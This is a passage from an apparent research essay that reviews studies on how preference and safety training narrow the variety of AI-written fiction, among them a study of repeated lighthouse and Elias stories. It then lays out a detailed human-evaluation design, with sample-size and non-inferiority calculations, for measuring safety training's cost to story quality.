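In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) looked for a particular repeated story and tried to trace its source. They asked four small models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the OLMo family, for 5,000 stories each, using prompts as simple as "Write a story." Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2%, a keeper in 48.1% and someone called Elias in 26.5%. More than half of the stories by Anthropic's model were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

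The name Elias occurs 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories but 2.7 times per million in a collection of contemporary novels, so human fiction doesn't explain its frequency. Hamilton and Mimno searched OLMo's public training data and identified 78,958 stories in the post-training portion. Under 4% of them contained any of the 11 words. The rate was 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

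The rising rate suggests that the words may come from preference data. The evidence for this is weaker than Li and colleagues imply when they cite the paper as tracing the words to that source. Supervised fine-tuning still supplied most of the stories with these words, because it included far more stories. In the DPO data, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the winning answer in each pair. DPO learns from the difference between winning and losing answers, so if 8% of the losing stories also had a lighthouse, those pairs would not clearly train the model to favor lighthouses. Counting the words in the losing answers would be an easy and informative next step.

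Hamilton and Mimno also offer an explanation that involves safety. Many of the stories in OLMo's post-training data were fan fiction about copyrighted characters, and several groups contained adult material or crude humour, which the finished model rarely writes. They speculate that training teaches models to avoid such stories and prefer the safest ones left, such as those about Elias tending his lamp, but they leave the idea to future work. Consistent with this idea, the source with the highest rate of the 11 words, 22.8%, was derived from WildGuardMix, a collection of safety examples. But that source contained only 101 stories, and a much larger set of instructions with multiple constraints had nearly the same rate, 20.4%.

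### Comparing training methods

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, is the best-known early evidence that preference training reduces the variety of models' output. They found that, compared with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF made models better at handling unfamiliar requests but made their answers less varied.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to four methods. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an old, small model, to follow instructions and then trained copies of it with PPO (the usual algorithm for RLHF), DPO, KTO (which needs only a good or bad label for each answer) and ORPO (which combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning). Each model answered every test prompt 16 times. All the methods except ORPO reduced variety,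 as measured by how similar the answers were in meaning. When the researchers averaged this measure with two other automated ones, the methods scored about the same.

This experiment is more relevant to safety than most work on sameness, because about half of the preference data concerned harmful requests and the earlier fine-tuning had used none. The same stage also added ordinary preferences about following instructions, so the design doesn't fully isolate the effect of adding safety preferences, although Janiak and colleagues say it does. Still, DPO cut the share of harmful requests that the model wrongly answered from 91% to 3% on one test set, with little change in the averaged variety score. This is some evidence that a large gain in safety needn't reduce variety much. The prompts tested instructions in general, though, and a model that stays varied on those could still become less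 varied on murder stories.

ORPO kept the most variety but was the least safe of the four, wrongly answering 50% of requests on the same test set. Its supervised component may explain both results by keeping the model closer to where it started, so they don't prove that variety and safety conflict.

### Variety among usable outputs

A model's outputs can also be varied without being useful. Suppose a base model writes 100 stories with 90 different plots, but only 20 stories are good enough to use, each with its own plot. An assistant writes 100 stories with 35 plots, and 95 of the stories are good enough, covering 32 plots. The assistant gives a writer more usable plots, even though its stories are less varied overall. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of reversal. Models trained on preferences produced more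 variety among outputs of adequate quality.

Their result is a serious objection to treating any fall in raw variety as a loss, but it depends on the quality threshold. If only exceptional stories counted, and the base model wrote six of them while the assistant wrote two, the base model would be ahead again. For fiction, readers would have to set the threshold, because automated scores don't measure originality reliably.

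Some methods increase variety without retraining the model. In Verbalized Sampling, the user asks for several answers and their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. Zhang and colleagues report that this produces 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in creative writing as a direct request, with no loss of accuracy or safety. If so, the model still had much of the missing variety, and users could recover it without removing the safety training. The probabilities may not be essential. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), Verbalized Sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers at once without probabilities, or worse, though that comparison used lists of answers to questions, not stories.

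Other repairs change preference training itself. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method by Chung and colleagues (2025) that gives more weight to answers unlike the others for the same prompt. The model then learns more from an unusual good story than from a good story that resembles many others. Another method, DivPO, selects training examples that are rare as well as good. Raters' familiarity bias still affects which stories count as good, but a rare story that raters prefer has more influence than it would in ordinary DPO. Human evaluators have tested at least one way of recovering variety. The evaluation by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, supported combining a base model with its assistant.

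### Asking people to judge sets

Readers can recognize a shared plot, which Distinct-n and Self-BLEU can't detect. The simplest human test is to show readers two stories that one model wrote for the same request and ask whether the two are essentially the same story. A study can then compare the share of "yes" answers between models with and without safety training. It should also include pairs of stories by different people, since people given the same prompt will repeat each other too.

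Readers can also sort a whole set into piles by plot. Counting the piles is a crude measure, because eight stories in one pile and two on their own make three piles, and so do four, three and three. A better one is

effective number of plots = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of stories in pile i. The lopsided set scores 1.5 and the even one 2.9. Sorting the same stories again by ending would show whether the plots still vary but every villain now repents, which is the kind of sameness that safety training seems most likely to cause. As with word counts, refusals need to stay out of the calculation.

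In a third test, readers see two sets of five stories and say which set they would rather choose from. The test is relevant to a novelist who generates several drafts and keeps one, but readers' preferences may reflect both quality and variety. Other readers would have to rate each story individually to separate the two.

One way to measure how much sameness bothers readers is to track how their ratings change over a series of stories. One group rates ten stories by the same model, each right after reading it, while another group does the same with ten stories by different authors. Ratings may drop in both groups as readers tire, so repetition explains only the extra drop in the first group. The test is expensive because each reader must read perhaps 5,000 words, and a few hundred ratings may come from only a few dozen sets. The number of sets matters more than the number of ratings, because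 a repeated detail, such as a character's name, affects every comparison within its set.

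## How to design a study that measures the cost

Researchers with an open base model, a published training recipe and money for a few thousand human judgments could directly measure how much safety training lowers the quality of a model's fiction. They would train two versions of the model that differ only in their safety data, have both write stories for the same requests, and ask readers to compare the results. Most of the effort would go into preventing other differences from affecting the comparison.

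### Training the two versions

Both versions start from the same base model. The safety version goes through the full training recipe, while the neutral version gets other material in place of the safety data, so that it trains for just as long. In the supervised fine-tuning stage of Tulu 3, this would mean replacing about 12% of the prompts.

The replacement data should match the safety data in total words rather than number of examples, because a refusal may be two sentences long while an answer to a gardening question fills a page. It should contain no fiction, which would give the neutral version extra practice at the task being tested. Each new example should also appear at the same point in the training order as the one it replaces, since changing the order of the prompts in the HARPO experiment changed the balance between good writing and accuracy.

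In preference optimisation, researchers likewise have to replace the comparisons in which raters chose the less harmful reply. If the recipe uses a reward model, they have to train a separate one for each version. Both versions can also learn caution from ordinary examples if a fully trained assistant wrote the answers. The researchers could search those answers for refusals and lectures and remove them from both versions' training data. Any caution that remains will make the two versions more alike, so the study will probably underestimate the cost.

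Training also involves chance, so two runs of the same recipe produce slightly different models. With only one run of each version, a small difference in the stories could come from either the safety data or luck. Training each version several times helps, but a few runs still leave room for chance. If safety training made no difference, all three safety runs would still score below all three neutral runs one time in 20. With four runs of each, this would happen one time in 70. Raters can divide their time among the runs, so adding runs requires more computing but no more reading.

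Before the evaluators read any stories, the researchers should confirm that the safety version refuses harmful requests more often than the neutral version. If it doesn't, finding no loss in quality would be very weak evidence that safety training leaves quality intact. They should also keep the neutral version private, because it will probably help with some requests that no developer would want a public model to answer.

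### Choosing the requests

The study needs a list of ordinary requests and a list of legitimate dark ones. The dark list might include a story about an unrepentant poisoner, a comic monologue by a bigot and a massacre told by one of the soldiers. Working writers could supply both lists from requests they have made. If the researchers instead collect dark requests that a chatbot has already refused, they will overestimate the quality cost for dark fiction in general.

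Two people should separately remove any request that would require usable instructions for causing harm. The lists must then stay fixed. Singh and colleagues froze their 160 story tasks before generating any of the stories they evaluated, so the results could not influence the choice of tasks.

The researchers should analyse the lists separately and collect enough judgments on each to support a conclusion about that list alone.

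### Generating the stories

Each version writes ten stories per request. A program randomly picks one story from each version for readers to compare, and no researcher reads the stories beforehand. The other stories can be used to count refusals and measure how similar each version's stories are to one another.

Both versions should use the same sampling settings, including temperature, which controls how often a model chooses unlikely words. Equal settings may still favour one version. West and Potts tested whether temperature explained why assistants were worse than base models at picking random numbers. They raised the assistants' temperature until the probabilities for the next word fragment were spread at least as widely as the base model's. The assistants' numbers were still much less evenly distributed, and some of the extra probability went to answers that weren't valid numbers. Changing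 the temperature may not cancel an effect of training, but it can change the quality of the text, so part of the study is worth repeating at a second setting.

Readers may favour longer stories, so every request can ask for about 500 words, and the analysis can adjust for any remaining difference in length. Li and colleagues made a similar adjustment in the checkpoint study to the automated measures that depend on length. But if safety training itself makes stories shorter, perhaps because the model leaves out a murder, adjusting for length removes part of the effect being studied. It is therefore better to report the result with and without the adjustment. Cutting every story to the same length would be worse, because it would remove the endings.

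A program can also remove headings, bold type and chatter such as "Here is your story", which might reveal which model version wrote the story. It should record any warnings or apologies before removing them, because they may be effects of safety training. The program must keep any moral that is part of the story.

A study should include refusals in its results, even though readers don't need to judge them. Suppose the safety version refuses 40 of 365 dark requests and the neutral version refuses none. Readers compare the other 325 pairs of stories and prefer the neutral version in 169 of them, or 52%. If each refusal counts as a loss for the safety version, the neutral version wins 209 of 365, or 57%. The 52% covers only the requests for which both versions wrote a story, while the 57% covers every request. The study should report both percentages and the number of refusals.

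### The trouble with prompting a base model

Many complaints about AI fiction compare assistants with the base model, which is a reason to include it, but it is hard to prompt fairly. It needs a prompt that a story would naturally follow, and the choice of prompt can affect the writing. If the prompt imitates an anthology and announces that the winning entry is about a man who poisoned his brother, the writing might improve, because such an announcement usually precedes a prize-winning story. If the prompt instead shows several requests, each followed by a finished story, the model may copy the style of the samples.

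Giving every model the same prompt doesn't solve the problem, because an assistant may respond to the anthology note by discussing the competition, and a base model may respond to a plain request with more requests. In Li and colleagues' control experiment, adding an instruction removed most of the base model's variety of style without any training, so the choice of prompt could easily have a larger effect than the safety training being studied.

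The comparison between the safety and neutral versions avoids this difficulty because both have learned the same chat format. If the researchers add the base model for reference, they should choose its prompts using requests outside the study, try at least two kinds of prompt, and report the results for each kind. They should leave the base model's stories out of the estimate of the quality cost.

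### Asking the readers

The study needs both a panel of experienced writers and a panel of ordinary readers. In *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) generally prefer large groups of readers to small groups of experts. They cite evidence that experts' judgments predict ordinary readers' reactions only to a limited extent, so neither panel can replace the other.

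Readers shouldn't know which version of the model wrote which story, or that the study concerns safety. Singh and colleagues hid the experimental condition, the automated scores and the other raters' ratings, and they randomised which story in each pair came first. Random order matters because some people favour the first text they read, and tired readers may judge the last pair differently from the first.

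Each reader should answer only one question. Van der Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's answers about different criteria were more closely correlated when the questions appeared together than when they appeared separately. One group could answer "Which story would you rather have received in reply to this request?" and another "Which story is more original?" The published results should include the exact wording of the questions. Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020), in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?*, point out that researchers rarely report their questions even though wording can bias the answers. For example, asking "How much does the ending weaken this story?" implies that the ending is weak.

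A few practice pairs of very good and very bad writing would help readers settle on a standard. The bad examples should have clumsy sentences or a muddled plot. An example in which a murderer suddenly repents would teach readers to look for the fault that the study is meant to measure.

Van der Lee and colleagues cite evidence that excluding people who fail attention checks can skew the demographics of a sample, and that the checks themselves can encourage careless or socially desirable answers. With dark fiction, exclusion could also remove the readers most likely to prefer the gentler version, because someone who dislikes a torture scene may skim it and then fail a question about it. A simple question about the plot is still useful, but researchers should decide on the exclusion rule in advance and also report the result with everybody included.

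### Protecting the readers

Some readers of the dark list will see murder, abuse and bigotry described from a character's point of view. Before they agree to take part, they need a specific warning, such as "Some stories contain sexual violence" rather than "sensitive content". They should be adults, and they should be able to skip any story or leave without losing pay. The study should also limit how many dark stories they read in one sitting. An ethics board should review the plan. West and Potts followed their board's guidelines and aimed to pay an average of $15 an hour, though their poems were about milder subjects (coffee and sleep).

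These protections also affect the results. People who agree to read about massacres probably like dark fiction more than people who decline. They may be the right audience for the poisoner's story, but recruiting separately for each list would give the two lists different kinds of reader. The groups stay comparable if everyone consents to dark material first and is then assigned to a list at random.

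Skipped stories may not be random either. If the neutral version's scenes are nastier, readers may skip its stories more often, and the remaining pairs will be the milder ones. The researchers should record which story a reader was on when they stopped. They can then check whether the conclusion changes when every skipped story is counted as a loss.

### Rating scales or pairwise comparisons

Average scores on a scale from 1 to 7 fit directly into the formula for the quality cost and show whether the stories were any good. But people use scales differently, and a reader who rarely scores above 4 has few numbers left to show small differences. A pairwise comparison avoids this problem because the reader only has to choose between two stories. Van der Lee and colleagues cite several studies in which ranking produced more reliable and consistent judgments than rating, and the order of the texts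 had less influence. They note that ranking requires many more judgments as the number of systems grows, but this hardly matters with two versions. For scales, they recommend asking several questions about each quality, because a single rating may not capture something as complex as fluency.

Pairwise comparison is the better main test for a small difference. But readers may prefer one story even when both are terrible, so a smaller group should also rate some of the stories on a seven-point scale.

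The Bradley–Terry model, introduced earlier for the poetry contests, turns wins into a difference in strength. If each version's strength is the exponential of a score θ, then

P(neutral beats safety) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_neutral − θ_safety))

and rearranging gives

θ_neutral − θ_safety = ln( P / (1 − P) )

If readers prefer the neutral version 60% of the time, the difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A 55% win rate gives 0.20, and 50% gives 0. With only two versions, the difference is the win rate in another form, but the analysis will need to add it to other influences on a reader's choice, and percentages can't be added this way.

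If readers can declare a tie, the researchers have to decide how to count it. Suppose the neutral version wins 24% of comparisons, loses 16% and ties 60%. Its win rate is 60% if ties are excluded, but only 54% if each tie counts as half a win. The second figure better describes how often a user would notice the difference. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* recommends statistical methods that handle ties, since good models may differ on only a few examples.

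### How many judgments

A study's power is the chance that it will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%, with a two-sided 5% test, meaning that a study of two equally good versions would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. If the true win rate is p, the number of independent comparisons required is roughly

n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

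The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a 60% win rate, the top of the fraction is 0.98 + 0.41 and the bottom is 0.1, so n is about 194. For 55%, the bottom is 0.05 and n rises to about 782, because halving the difference from 50% roughly quadruples n.

These numbers assume that every comparison is independent. They aren't if ten people read the same pair. Suppose one of the stories happens to have a wonderful last line. Most of the ten will choose it, and their verdicts will say more about that story than about the version that wrote it. If m people judge each pair and their verdicts have a correlation of ρ, the study needs more ratings by a factor of

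1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten ratings per pair and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8. Instead of 782 comparisons, the study then needs about 2,190 ratings, spread over 219 pairs. With three ratings per pair, the factor is 1.4.

| True win rate | Bradley–Terry difference | Independent comparisons | Ratings, three per pair | Ratings, ten per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.62 | 85 | 119 | 238 |
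| 60% | 0.41 | 194 | 272 | 543 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 782 | 1,095 | 2,190 |
| 52% | 0.08 | 4,903 | 6,864 | 13,728 |

Adding readers can't make up for a shortage of stories. With 100 pairs and a correlation of 0.2 between readers' judgments of the same pair, even an unlimited number of readers would provide no more information than 500 independent comparisons. Models write stories faster than people can read them, so it is efficient to use many requests with few readers for each. One reader per pair would be the most efficient, but researchers couldn't measure how often readers agree. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) similarly recommends planning around the number of independent units, such as distinct prompts, because a model's responses vary much less than people's and counting every response makes a study look more powerful than it is.

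Three readers judging each of 365 pairs would give 1,095 ratings, enough to detect a 55% win rate on one list. If reading and comparing two 500-word stories takes five minutes, the ratings would take about 91 hours and cost about $1,370 at $15 an hour. If each reader judged ten pairs, the study would need 110 readers. Adding the second list would double the cost, and adding a second question would double it again. Experts would cost more and are harder to find, so perhaps 25 of them would each judge about 44 pairs over several weeks.

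Most past evaluations were far smaller. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers at one 2019 conference on language technology. In 69% of the experiments, people judged 100 texts or fewer, most commonly with three ratings per text. Card and colleagues estimate that, with the variation typical of such data, 100 texts with three ratings each can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 7. The drop from 6.0 to 5.8 used earlier to illustrate a quality cost is one-sixth of that.

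A small study can also exaggerate the differences it finds. In an example from Card and colleagues, 65% of people prefer one of two systems. A sample of 100 people has more than an 80% chance of detecting this preference, and a sample of 25 has about a 30% chance. But with 25 people, a result is significant only if at least 18 prefer the same system, so any study that detects the preference will report it as 72% or more. If journals and websites mostly publish significant results, readers will overestimate the difference.

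A study that counts refusals or softened stories needs a different sample-size calculation, because it compares rates between versions. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) planned a comparison of this kind and needed 796 observations per condition to detect a difference between 50% and 57%. The paper calls this figure an approximate benchmark, because the calculation assumed independent observations and the final analysis used repeated measurements.

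### Allowing for repeated readers and requests

The factor for ratings of the same pair leaves out another kind of repetition. Each reader judges ten pairs, and someone who hates violence may choose the gentler story in all ten. A mixed-effects model can account for readers and requests together. For the dark list, it might take the form

log-odds that the reader prefers the neutral version = β + reader + request + run

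Here β is the overall Bradley–Terry difference. The "reader" term is how far a reader leans towards the neutral version compared with other readers, and the other terms do the same for each request and each pair of training runs. The model treats the readers, requests and runs as samples from larger populations whose leanings average zero, so the uncertainty in β reflects the chance that the study picked unusual ones. With three or four runs per version, the estimate for runs will be rough.

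The amount of variation is also a result. Suppose β is 0.20, so a typical reader prefers the neutral version 55% of the time, and the readers' leanings have a standard deviation of 1. A reader one standard deviation above average would prefer the neutral version 77% of the time, and a reader one below would prefer it 31% of the time. Describing that as a slight general preference for the neutral version would be misleading. The request terms could similarly show that the loss depends on the subject, for instance that nearly all of it came from stories with sexual content. Van der Lee and colleagues recommend these models partly because a system may do well on one kind of text and badly on another.

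Another solution is to have every reader judge every response. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), 47 people each evaluated ten models' answers to the same 62 questions, for a total of 29,140 evaluations. This meant that no reader's harshness could favour one model. But each person spent about 60 hours, and each model still answered only 62 questions. In a pairwise study, every reader already judges both versions each time, so the same hours would be better spent on more requests.

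For their automated scores, Singh and colleagues drew 160 tasks at random from their list of 160, allowing repeats, kept all six models' results for each task drawn, and recalculated the average. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the spread of the averages showed how much the result depended on the choice of tasks. This method works well when there is one source of repetition, and it is simpler and easier to explain than a mixed-effects model.

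With so many sources of variation, no short formula gives an exact sample size, so Card and colleagues recommend simulation. The researchers assume a true difference and plausible amounts of variation, generate thousands of simulated datasets, and run the planned analysis on each. The power is the share of datasets in which the analysis finds a significant difference in the right direction. Researchers can estimate the variation from a pilot study, but a small pilot will estimate it poorly, so they should try a range of values.

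The analysis should also test directly whether the quality loss is larger on the dark list than on the ordinary one, because two nearly equal losses could easily produce a significant result for dark stories and a non-significant one for ordinary stories. Detecting a difference in loss between the lists takes about twice as many ratings on each list as detecting a loss of the same size on one list.

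### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no cost"

Suppose readers prefer the neutral version in 53% of comparisons, with a 95% interval from 49.5% to 56.5%. The result isn't significant, but it doesn't show that there was no loss of quality, because the data are compatible with a 56% win rate as well as with no difference. A smaller study would have a wider interval and be more likely to find "no significant difference", so treating that finding as evidence of no loss would reward developers for recruiting too few readers.

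A non-inferiority test, a method familiar from drug trials, assumes that the loss in quality is too large unless the data show otherwise. Before collecting data, the researchers choose a margin, the largest loss they would accept as unimportant. They can claim that the loss from safety training is smaller than this only if the whole interval lies below the margin. The table below shows possible results with a margin of 55%. The first four rows assume 1,095 ratings, equivalent to 782 independent comparisons.

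| Neutral version preferred | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 47.5% to 54.5% | Any cost is smaller than the margin |
| 53% | 49.5% to 56.5% | Inconclusive |
| 54% | 50.5% to 57.5% | There is a cost, which may or may not exceed the margin |
| 60% | 56.6% to 63.4% | The cost exceeds the margin |
| 52%, with 5,000 independent comparisons | 50.6% to 53.4% | There is a cost, but it is smaller than the margin |

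If the two versions are equally good, 782 independent comparisons give about an 80% chance of ruling out a loss beyond the margin. If raters actually prefer the version without safety training 51% of the time, the chance falls to about 61%.

In Singh and colleagues' human ratings, the interval for the loss of originality reached 0.380 points, so with a margin of 0.2 they could not have claimed that gradual instructions left originality unharmed. The automated originality scores would have passed the test easily, which is another reason to decide in advance which scores count.

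Choosing the margin means judging what matters to users, and a generous margin would let almost any model pass. A company defending its safety training has a reason to choose 60%, while a critic has one to choose 51%. They could agree on a figure before the study, or ask writers how often another model would have to give them a better story before they switched. Dark and ordinary requests may need different margins.

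Careless reading also makes non-inferiority easier to claim, whereas in an ordinary test it makes a real difference harder to detect. Both happen because readers who click at random move the win rate towards 50%. If the true win rate is 56% and a fifth of the ratings are random, the expected result is 0.8 × 56% + 0.2 × 50%, or 54.8%, just inside the margin. The study therefore needs some pairs with a known answer. In some, one story could have two paragraphs in the wrong order, to check that people are reading. In others, an editor could soften the ending of one story, to check that readers can tell which story follows the request better. If they can't, the panel's failure to find a loss of quality is weak evidence that there is none.

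### Judging sets and revisions

Pairwise comparisons will miss sameness among a version's stories, so some readers should judge sets of stories, as described earlier. The ten stories per request are enough for a reader to see five from each version, in random order, and say which set has more variety. Detecting a 60% preference between sets would still take about 194 independent comparisons. Reading ten 500-word stories takes perhaps 25 minutes, so the comparisons would take roughly 80 hours. The simpler test with two stories by the same version takes less reading, but several such pairs from one request are not independent either.

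The expert panel could also revise some of the stories. Van der Lee and colleagues suggest having people edit generated text and measuring the changes, because writers often work alongside these systems. A novelist could revise a randomly chosen story, without knowing which version it is, until she would be willing to use it. A program would record her time and the share of words she changes. These measurements would show how much harder a softened plot is to repair than an added moral, which a simple preference can miss. Some writers will give up, and the researchers should record that as a result instead of dropping the story.

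### Fixing the plan in advance

A study like this involves dozens of small choices, such as how to count ties, whom to exclude and whether to adjust for length. Each could be reasonable, but researchers who try several combinations can usually find one that supports what they already believe. Preregistration helps prevent this by having researchers publish a dated plan before collecting the data. It is uncommon in this field, and even stating a hypothesis is unusual. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites a survey in which 13% of text generation papers stated their hypotheses explicitly and 23% reported statistical tests of their human evaluations.

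*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends that the plan specify the model and its version, the temperature, the prompt variations, the checks on the result, and the limits of the eventual claims. A plan for measuring the quality cost should also specify the two request lists, the replacement data, the number of training runs, the rules for refusals and ties, and the non-inferiority margin.

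The plan also has to specify when to stop collecting ratings. If the researchers test the data after each fifth of the ratings and stop as soon as they see a significant result, their chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. They can avoid this by fixing the number of ratings in advance or by using a stricter threshold for each early test.

Testing several outcomes raises the chance of a false positive. With two lists and two panels, the study has four main tests. The Bonferroni correction, which van der Lee and colleagues describe as a simple remedy, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, giving 1.25% for each. Detecting a 55% win rate would then take about 1,112 independent comparisons per test instead of 782. The researchers could save money by choosing one main outcome, perhaps ordinary readers' preferences on the dark list, and presenting the rest as exploratory.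 The exploratory results are still worth publishing, because a surprising pattern can become the main question of the next study.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, asks developers to state the smallest effect their study could detect, how they handled multiple comparisons and early stopping, and whether their observations were independent. Those details would let a reader see whether a claim of "no loss in quality" came from 2,000 ratings or from 50. Publishing the anonymised ratings, as Card and colleagues recommend, would let critics apply their own margin. The stories should accompany the ratings where possible, after a check for dangerous instructions, so that people who distrust the panel can read the poisoner's two confessions and decide for themselves.
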